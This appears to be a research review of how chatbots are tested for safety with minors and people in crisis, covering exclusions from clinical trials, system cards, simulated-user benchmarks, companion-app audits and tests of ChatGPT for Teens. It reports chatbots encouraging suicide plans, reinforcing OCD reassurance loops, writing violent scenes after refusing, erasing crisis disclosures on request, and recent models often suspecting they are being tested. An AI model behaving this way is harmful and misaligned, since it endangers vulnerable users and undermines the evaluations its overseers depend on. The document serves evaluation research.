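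Trials of apps and online therapy usually exclude people at risk of suicide. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) cites two reviews of digital treatments for depression and anxiety, which found that between 60% and 90% of trials excluded people for suicide risk. In one review, about 70% of trials excluded people for recent suicidal thoughts, for instance in the past two weeks, and 33% for current thoughts, plans or intent. Nearly 15% excluded anyone with a history of suicidality, such as a past attempt. Some trials used more than one of these rules.

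The choice of exclusion rule makes a large difference to how many people a trial leaves out. Jaroszewski and colleagues studied a smartphone therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with perceived flaws in their appearance. They excluded people who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past month, which ruled out 4 of the 107 people screened. Of the 80 who joined, about 40% had had active suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives and 10% had attempted suicide. Excluding everyone with either history would have removed about two in five participants.

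Exclusion can also continue after a trial begins. Wellness Together Canada was a free, government-funded website that offered mental health services, including crisis support, and two million people visited it in a year. Basnet and Chaiton (*Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, 2024) planned to test it with 2,000 adults. They barred anyone whose questionnaire answers indicated a risk of suicide. They also planned to withdraw any participant who reported suicidal thoughts at any of six later assessments.

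The withdrawal rule damages the evidence more than the entry rule does. If the website made some users suicidal, those users would leave the trial when their results mattered most. The investigators could still compare how many people each group lost, but they would not learn whether those people recovered. The main outcome, the change in anxiety over six months, would be measured disproportionately in people who had stayed well.

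Many trials would not detect such a change. Hudson and colleagues found that only 36 of the 89 youth depression trials reported monitoring the risk of suicide or self-harm during treatment. Some of the others may have monitored it without reporting it.

Reviewers can then add more exclusions. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of trials for depression and anxiety, left out children under 14, people at risk of suicide, and people with psychotic disorders or dementia. It cites guardian consent and ethical restrictions as the reason for excluding children. These are reasons for care when researchers recruit children, but they don't apply to reading completed trials.

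### Chatbot trials

Some chatbot trials include ill people. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to either Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or a waiting list.

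Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms in what it calls the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Its description of the participants differs from the researchers' own. It gives their number as 106, which apparently counts only those who received Therabot, and it describes the third group as people diagnosed with an eating disorder, whereas Heinz and colleagues describe them as at high risk of one. This difference in diagnosis matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to patients with established anorexia.

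Nobody under 18 took part in the Therabot trial. This gap is most serious for eating disorders, which often begin in adolescence. A 14-year-old whose parents control her meals may also respond differently than an adult to a chatbot's advice about food. Because Therabot was designed for therapy, the trial's results don't transfer easily to a general chatbot that a teenager opens for homework and then confides in.

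In the controlled part of their 2025 research on emotional use, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 adults use ChatGPT, a general chatbot, for four weeks. Random assignment makes this better evidence about effects than a survey. But because the participants were adults recruited by researchers, the study offers no direct evidence on whether teenagers become dependent on a chatbot or on what happens when someone turns to one in a crisis.

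The evidence is thinner for suicidal users. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) searched six databases and found 2,521 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable studies and adding four newer ones, they had 11. One was a pilot randomized trial, and another was only a study protocol. Several tested chatbots on written cases, without patients. The models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026 standards.

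*A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* reports a trial that enrolled patients in psychiatric hospitals, so the shortage of such trials isn't because they are impossible. Elbarbary and colleagues also found much technical work on suicide and AI. Of the 134 papers they rejected after reading them in full, 61 described computer systems with no clinical application.

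### Products that bar minors

Anthropic's adult-only rule for Claude.ai is a weak reason not to test how Claude treats children, because the rule covers only Anthropic's own app. Anthropic also lets other companies build products on its models, and it sets additional requirements for those that serve minors, as Mock and Parham note. A 12-year-old could legitimately use Claude through one of these products, so Anthropic needs to know how the model responds to 12-year-olds even if no child ever gets past the rule on Claude.ai.

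Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s removed a feature that young people were already using. If the restriction works, it prevents harm from that feature, but it also stops the company from learning from those conversations. Any harm or benefit from the restriction itself would happen elsewhere, since some teenagers may have turned to friends and others to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Character.AI could tell from its usage figures that they had left, but not where they went.

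### What developers report

Developers report a model's safety tests at release in a system card, which some companies call a model card. The card is the main public record of these private tests, and companies differ in how much they report about minors and people in crisis.

Anthropic's cards are among the more detailed. The table of contents of one card lists separate sections for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Anthropic has described testing how the model handles suicide and self-harm with messages written for the tests. Some present a user at clear risk, some are harmless, and others leave the user's intent unclear. Anthropic runs these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude.ai gives the model before each conversation, so that the results reflect the model itself.

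The cards do contain unflattering results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic said changes to Claude.ai's system prompt had largely dealt with these problems and that it was working on fixing them through training in later models.

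The child safety improvements from that repair may not reach the children who are allowed to use Claude. Claude.ai bars minors, and a teenager who reaches the model through another company's app gets that company's instructions. These teenagers would have to wait for better training or rely on the other company to write equally good instructions.

Later results were mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes performance on user wellbeing and child safety as comparable to the previous Opus model. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The single requests covered many kinds of harm, so the decline does not necessarily involve vulnerable users. By November 9, Anthropic had announced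 a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Even models from the same company are hard to compare. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic scored Claude Mythos Preview's responses as appropriate 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. *Section 8*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, attributes the rise to updated graders, which checked whether the model referred people to crisis services and was clear about the role of an AI. If Anthropic scored the two models differently, part of the 30-point gain may come from the new scoring rather than better responses.

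OpenAI also reports on users in crisis and has separate evaluations for users under 18. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, saw no improvement in the mental health and self-harm results for GPT-5.5. In *GPT 5.5*, he also objects that OpenAI measured only whether a reply broke its policy. The objection is a good one, because a vague referral might break no rule and still be little use. When Mock and Parham compared several models, all recognized an adolescent's explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but some offered only a vague referral, while others asked about immediate danger and helped the adolescent reach a real person.

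Google describes its protections for teenagers mainly as policies. *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* lists restrictions on showing minors content that promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise, and automated checks that can block a reply or substitute a safer one. These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't show how often they fail.

Google's cards also take some effort to follow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach and safety policies, which makes it harder to tell which tests the company repeated on the new model. Readers also have many releases to keep up with, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists ten Gemini cards that the company published or updated between July and early November 2026.

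xAI's cards have a different focus. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, together with dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, weapons and harmful manipulation. Its stated scope has no category for how the model treats minors or people in crisis. xAI may test these things privately, but a parent or researcher could not tell from that list.

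The refusal tests in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) include requests for help with creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. The user in these tests is someone trying to exploit children, so a model could refuse every such request and still give a 13-year-old the same diet plan it would give an adult.

"Child safety" can therefore mean stopping adults from harming children or treating child users well, and a single score for both could hide a failure in either. To make the difference visible, system cards could include a version of the query profile, in which each developer would state how many of its test conversations involved a user who appeared to be a minor or in crisis, and how many of those lasted longer than one message. Developers could report these counts without publishing the conversations, which they might reasonably want to keep private so that nobody could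 train a model to pass the test.

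## Tests with written profiles and simulated users

A developer whose tests contain few messages from vulnerable people can write more such messages. Researchers can describe a user in a paragraph or instruct a language model to play a simulated user in conversation. Both methods give evidence only about the AI's responses. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the invented user resembles a real one and whether the grader can recognize a harmful reply.

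### The same question from different people

The simplest design keeps the question fixed and changes the information about the person asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) did this for health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions that anyone might ask. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles.

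A language model acting as a judge scored each answer twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once with a user profile provided. The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Scores for users with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly, and for the middle group only health advice scored a point lower.

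The drop shows that a grader without information about the user can miss a risk. It does not show that the tested models ignore vulnerability, because they had no information about the users either. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. Scores for highly vulnerable users then rose to almost 4, still about a point below what the judge gave when it did not know who was asking. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

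Nobody checked this judge against human experts. It may mark down almost any advice when the person is described as poor, ill and isolated, which could account for some of the two-point drop. The pattern held for all three tested models and both subjects, but the same judge graded everything, so this consistency doesn't rule out a bias in the judge.

A later study with a similar title, *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), gave the tested models the information from the start. The researchers took 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum and put each one to three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6), both alone and with 16 versions of a short fictional biography. Every biography disclosed two of three characteristics (race, gender and body mass index, or BMI), and 70% also mentioned an eating disorder. Claude then graded the answers for seven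 kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behavior or helping to conceal symptoms, and the researchers converted the grades into a score out of 100.

High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the question came without a biography. The questions often contained jargon from eating disorder communities, but the models frequently missed these clues. An explicit mention of an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points. This helps only users who recognize they are ill and are willing to say so, but many people with eating disorders see their behavior as progress toward a goal.

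Body size made the largest difference among the other characteristics. Answers to the same question were about 15 points safer when the biography gave a low BMI, and Qwen's were 25 points safer. Women also received safer answers than men, and White users safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were mostly under five points. Wang and colleagues think the models rely on a stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, White women. Some extra caution toward underweight users is justified, because further weight loss is more dangerous for them. But people with a higher BMI can also have serious eating disorders, and the higher-BMI users in this test asked questions from the same forum.

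A clinician with expertise in eating disorders graded the answers to 30 of the questions to check Claude's grading. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Compared with the clinician, Claude underestimated the risk in 18% of cases and overestimated it in 7%. The clinician saw only answers given without a biography, and did not see the original questions. The check therefore supports the grading in general but not the comparison between thin and heavy users, the study's most striking result.

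### How a simulated conversation works

Researchers have built multi-turn tests, which score a whole conversation, because a single answer cannot show what happens when a user insists, changes the subject or gradually reveals more. Two of the best documented are VERA-MH, which the American mental health company Spring Health developed to test responses to suicide risk, and SIM-VAIL, an academic test that covers a wider range of mental health problems.

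In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 user profiles for SIM-VAIL by combining five conditions with six things a user might want from the chatbot. The conditions were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). A user might want, for example, agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky.

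*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 simulated users. Clinicians chose to include 30 users each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 at no risk as a control group. The team randomly assigned other features, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose. It left out race, and withheld names from the model playing the user, because such details might prompt the model to act out a stereotype.

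A language model then plays the user. In early versions of VERA-MH, the model wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues told the model to match the style of the person in the profile and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many of the simulated users then ended their conversations in apparent frustration.

The tested chatbot replies to each message, and the simulated user responds to that reply. A SIM-VAIL conversation lasts at most 10 turns, each made up of a message and a reply. For VERA-MH, Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per profile, each with up to 30 turns.

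Next, a judge scores the conversation against a rubric, a written guide to what counts as a good or bad response. The VERA-MH rubric asks whether the chatbot:

- detects signs of risk
- asks about them directly
- guides the user to human help
- is supportive
- respects the limits of what an AI should do

The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, instead of receiving the whole rubric at once. It starts with the most serious failures under each heading. As soon as it finds a failure, it assigns a rating and moves to the next heading, so a developer can see which behavior led to the rating.

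Finally, clinicians grade some of the same conversations to check the judge. In Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, an early version of the VERA-MH judge matched clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the heading, and tended to be too lenient. The clinicians also disagreed with one another, so it was unclear which ratings the judge should have matched.

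Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, repeated the check with the narrower questions and better training for the raters. Six clinicians took part, with three grading each of 90 conversations. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

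A majority view smooths out the errors of individual raters, which makes it easier to match, so the second figure doesn't mean that the judge was better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more rater, agreement across the group was 0.76, so the judge behaved much like another clinician. But it gave a milder rating to between 15% and 23% of the items that the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm, depending on which model served as the judge. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, so a check by outsiders would carry more weight.

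Weilnhammer and colleagues first reported a check of SIM-VAIL by one psychiatrist, the lead author. The Nature Medicine version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), includes a validation study with a group of clinicians. The University of Oxford describes the clinicians' agreement with the judge as substantial.

### What SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH found

The chatbots in the VERA-MH validation study were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only 1.5% of the clinicians' ratings recorded a failure to detect risk, so the chatbots would easily have passed a test that scored only detection. But in 53% of ratings, the chatbot never properly established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 15% it gave no specific 24-hour crisis service, and in 10% it told the user that they had a particular mental health condition.

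SIM-VAIL covered nine models from five developers, with three conversations for each combination of model and profile, or 810 in all. Weilnhammer and colleagues found concerning behavior with almost every kind of user. It was worst for users with psychosis or mania and mildest for those with OCD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall and Grok 4 worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, but this was not true of the Grok models.

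Behavior also became more concerning as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which a reply that would be harmless or kind to most people worsens a particular illness. For example, someone with OCD asks whether a surface is contaminated, and the chatbot reassures them. The relief is brief, so they ask again, and each answer strengthens the habit of asking. A judge that saw only one of those replies would probably approve of it. When the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, later exchanges became safer, according to the University of Oxford. This is better evidence of a loop than the upward trend alone, because it shows that the chatbot's earlier replies affect what follows.

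None of these figures measures how often real conversations go wrong. The model playing the user in SIM-VAIL is set up to draw out bad behavior, and the University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates for ordinary use. The result for each combination, such as Grok 4 with a manic user who wants praise, comes from only three conversations.

### Tests based on documented cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to serious harm, whereas SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH start from clinical knowledge of what might go wrong. There were three cases each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote variations on every case for users of different ages, genders and incomes, producing 2,160 scenarios. It then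 wrote the user's side of each conversation, with the user's condition worsening from one stage to the next.

Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini rated each reply as likely to improve the situation, worsen it or make no difference. It rated 37% of the replies as likely to make things worse. The average share of helpful replies ranged from 87% for GPT-5 to 26% for Euryale, a hobbyist-adapted model popular for role-play. The models did worse at the first signs of distress than in most later stages, when the danger was more obvious.

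There are good reasons to distrust the 37% figure. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user got worse however well the chatbot replied. The judge received a description of the scenario, including its expected harmful outcome, but not the earlier conversation, which could make an ordinary reply look like a step toward that outcome. GPT-5 wrote the messages it was tested on, and a smaller model from the same family graded it, which may have helped it rank first. Archiwaranguprok et al. had a colleague with a background in psychology review a sample of scenarios for plausibility, but they don't report comparing the judge's ratings with clinicians' ratings.

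These problems affect the comparison between age groups less, because they apply to every group. Elderly users had 23.5% lower odds than other adults of receiving a reply that helped rather than harmed, while children had 14% higher odds. These differences are much smaller than those between models, and demographics accounted for only about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

### Companion apps

Most simulated tests connect directly to a developer's model, bypassing the app that people use. This matters for companion apps, whose makers design characters to form a relationship with the user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the public versions of six products. The team came mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

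They wrote six profiles, two of them of teenagers, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. A language model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5.4 then flagged harmful behavior, such as confirming hopeless beliefs, encouraging a plan or discouraging contact with other people. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five flags.

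| Product | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character that someone in distress might be most likely to choose had the worst result. Even the two safest products received at least one flag in almost half of their conversations. Recognizing the danger did not guarantee a safe response. Grok recognized the crisis in 85% of conversations, but all of its conversations with users who had a plan contained five or more flags.

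Six professionals reviewed the rubric's definitions and largely agreed with them, but they did not check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favor some developers' models, and GPT-5.4 came from the same company as GPT-5.5. Such a bias could affect the order of the two safest products, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10% to 92.5%.

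### Simulated children

Designers of simulated tests sometimes leave children out too. Belli and colleagues omitted young people from the first ten VERA-MH profiles because testing for that age group raises many extra considerations. The reason was practical, since a good response to a suicidal 13-year-old may involve a parent or a school. But as with the gaps in public benchmarks, leaving young people out protected no one, because the test uses simulated users.

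The KORA benchmark, released in 2026, focuses on children. Wang and colleagues, who modeled their own grading on KORA, report that it covers eight categories of risk and three age groups, and also varies the child's motivation. Separate age groups are useful because a frank answer about dieting or sex may suit an older teenager but be wrong for a young child, and a single score for "minors" would hide that difference.

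In the companion app study, the apps averaged 10.6 flags per conversation when the two teenage users expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 4.2 for the general chatbots. A teenager in crisis who gets around Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s could therefore be badly served.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written scenarios about ordinary medical problems and asked them to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

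When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others did not act on a correct suggestion. The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users, who did better than the real users and whose results did not predict where real users failed.

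These models are old, and a newer one might ask for the missing symptom. That would improve the result for real people but would not show that simulated users had become more realistic. The participants were also adults calmly working through someone else's illness. People who are frightened, psychotic or 12 years old probably differ even more from a language model's simulation of them. Simulation may also fail to predict results on a developer's own product, since OpenAI's simulated tests have given different results from its data on live conversations.

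Clinicians who read the VERA-MH conversations rated the simulated users on a scale from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.4 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The level of risk that clinicians perceived matched the profile in 72% of ratings, and in almost all the mismatches the user seemed less suicidal than intended. The level of openness they perceived matched the profile only 37% of the time. A developer who believed it was testing responses to guarded, high-risk users may therefore have been testing responses to users who were easier to respond to or simply different.

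Bentley and colleagues found that the judge agreed with clinicians about equally well whether or not the user seemed realistic. This is reassuring about the grading but not about the conversations, because a judge can accurately grade how a chatbot responded to messages that the simulated person would never have written.

Wang and colleagues piloted multi-turn conversations, but the simulated users steered away from the original question. The researchers could no longer separate the effect of the biography from the effect of the changed subject, so they kept to single answers. This made the biography's effect easier to isolate, but they learned nothing about how the models would behave later in a conversation.

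Test length is also a problem. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, points out that harmful exchanges in reported cases have often run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks, while many multi-turn tests stop after about five turns. When OpenAI ran a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A ten-turn test could have missed much of this difference. Morrin recommends periodically checking short tests against much longer conversations to show how far the short ones can be trusted.

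A model being tested may also suspect that the user is not real. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested, although it measured this in alignment tests, not crisis conversations.

Making simulated users more realistic would not let researchers measure how an AI system affects a person's state of mind. Morrin notes that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A simulated user has no state of mind that could improve or worsen, so if it writes that it feels calmer, the researcher learns only what a language model produces as a plausible next message.

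### When experts disagree

Checking a judge against clinicians assumes that clinicians agree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with three psychiatrists. After a 90-minute training session, each rated the same 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

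Agreement between the raters was poor. The study's main measure, the intraclass correlation, estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on which quality was rated, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Replies about hallucinations and about suicide and self-harm caused some of the largest disagreements, while replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder caused the smallest.

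These low figures overstate how much the psychiatrists usually disagreed. The measure falls when the replies are all of similar quality, because there is little difference to detect. On a five-point scale, the average deviation for suicide-related replies was about 0.6 of a point. But some of the disagreement was large and consistent. When rating whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another mostly gave scores from 3 to 5.

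Interviews with the psychiatrists showed why they disagreed. The strict psychiatrist wanted every reply to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not pretend to offer therapy. More training would not necessarily make them agree, because each understood the question and had a defensible answer.

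The VERA-MH clinicians agreed with each other much more than the three psychiatrists did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.147. The narrow questions and the feedback raters received between rounds probably explain much of the difference. Raters can agree more easily on whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts than on how empathetic it was. But when the VERA-MH clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

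Narrow questions can also hide a disagreement by settling it in advance. The VERA-MH rubric marks a chatbot down for failing to remind the user that it is an AI, the point on which the two psychiatrists disagreed. Clinicians who apply that rule will agree about whether the reminder was there, even if some of them think it unnecessary. High agreement therefore shows that people can apply a rubric consistently, but whether the rubric rewards the right behavior depends on who wrote it and how the replies affect the people who receive them.

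Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping experts' ratings separate instead of averaging them. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither chose. A developer could instead publish how its model scores by each expert's standard and say which standard it tried to meet.

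## Tests by adults posing as teenagers or people in crisis

An adult tester, rather than a language model, can play the vulnerable user. The tester signs up with a teenager's age, or writes as someone in crisis, and uses the live product as any customer would. Some testers send a fixed list of messages so they can repeat the test later or compare products. Others improvise in character so they can react to the chatbot's replies. Reviewers then score the conversation and anything else the product did.

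Adults who pose as teenagers or people in crisis on a chatbot account test the whole product, with its safeguards on. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, runs on the same model as ordinary ChatGPT. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it classifies as belonging to teenagers. A tester who connected directly to the model would miss most of these, including the alerts that ChatGPT can send to parents.

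That tester would also miss some odd failures. While one of the Institute's testers was describing worsening symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT showed a prompt to pick the better of two replies. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it showed a request for an App Store rating.

### ChatGPT before and after the teen launch

The Institute had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between July 13 and August 17, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch, from August 25 to September 28. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each, on subjects including mental health, homework, friendship and roleplay.

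The mental health set had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
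| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT made 74% of the warranted referrals, which is the basis for the headline finding that it missed more than one in four. This is a poor result, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis. But the rate before the launch was only 77%, and the difference amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance.

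The overall drop in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is harder to dismiss, but the change varied greatly by subject. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. The share fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the experts thought none of them needed one.

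Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. After the launch, only 13% did. Replies were also about half as long, which may explain part of the drop. They were harder to read as well, with the average reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison cannot show that the teen features caused any of the differences between them. The Institute also did not measure how well its raters agreed. That matters little for counting hotlines, but more for judging whether a reply was clinically sound, because psychiatrists can differ widely on that.

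ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both rounds, and it generally would not assist with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Clinical reviewers thought much of its crisis advice was sound. ChatGPT was less consistent about violence, and sometimes said it would not play a scene and then wrote it. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

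To find out what triggers a parental alert, the Institute opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four teenagers, aged 13 to 17, in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert, although all included explicit disclosures.

The rest of the testing produced four alerts, on two accounts that testers had used for hundreds of prompts. Before the launch, one account received two alerts, the first three hours after its first crisis disclosure and the second three days after it. After the launch, the other account received two, each within an hour of testing on the subject. The Institute concluded from this pattern that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations.

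Four alerts are not much to base that on. The first alert after the launch is dated August 28, three days into the second round, so it needed days of account history rather than weeks, unless testers had used that account earlier. The other alert after the launch is dated September 11, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts for eating disorders, so an alert of that kind could not have come much sooner, however long the account's history was.

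### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Associated Press story *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. The Institute checked its new accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

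OpenAI is right about the accounts linked for less than three hours. Those accounts can't show how alerts work once the alerts are active, so the test was smaller than it first appeared. The accounts linked for longer are still evidence against OpenAI. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI warned in its documentation of possible delays when parents changed their controls. But OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft, so parents who linked accounts during the test had only the vaguer warning.

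Using a new account also makes the test less realistic. Most teenagers who confide in ChatGPT have probably used it before, if only for homework. Few would open an account, link it to a parent and disclose suicidal thoughts within minutes. If alerts do depend on an account's history, the test's results apply to very few teenagers.

In rare cases, a worried parent might link the accounts on the day a child is in trouble. According to OpenAI, that parent would receive no alert for about three hours. This is a gap for new users whether or not history matters.

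The Institute goes further and argues that a teenager with months of ordinary use may be no better protected when a first crisis comes. That is plausible, but the test included no account with that history. To check the claim, testers would have to use some accounts only for homework and games for a month or two, and then disclose a crisis once. Comparing the results with those from new accounts that had been linked for a full day would separate the effect of history from the effect of the delay in linking.

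Faster alerts are possible. In the Institute's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But ChatGPT has far more users, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many parents.

OpenAI's second objection concerns the adult-registered accounts that never switched to the teen version. The company says it deliberately looks for several signs of age instead of accepting a user's stated age, and can take up to two weeks to decide (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). In the meantime, it gives the user some extra protection, though less than the teen version provides.

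The Institute tested those accounts for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Seven days is too short to show that the accounts would never have switched, but the test shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version, even if they tell ChatGPT their age.

OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, since an adult might mention being 13 in a joke or a story. But in its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised that users would automatically get the teen version if "they state their age is between 13 and 17". OpenAI may have meant the age given at sign-up, but a parent could easily read this as covering a child who tells the chatbot their age.

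OpenAI says its larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed hotline resources to under-18 users more often during the period of the test, according to Fried. This could be consistent with the Institute's results, because the Institute sent the same prompts in both rounds, while real teenagers may have written about different things in September than in July, when most were on vacation. ChatGPT could also display hotlines more often overall while missing more of the people who need one, particularly if it shows them to teenagers asking about attention problems. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often ChatGPT names a hotline in conversations that warrant one.

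The tester, the Youth AI Safety Institute, also has interests. It takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including companies whose products it rates. ABC News reports that the institute's parent organization, Common Sense Media, receives funding from OpenAI. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI were backing the same California ballot measure on AI and children.

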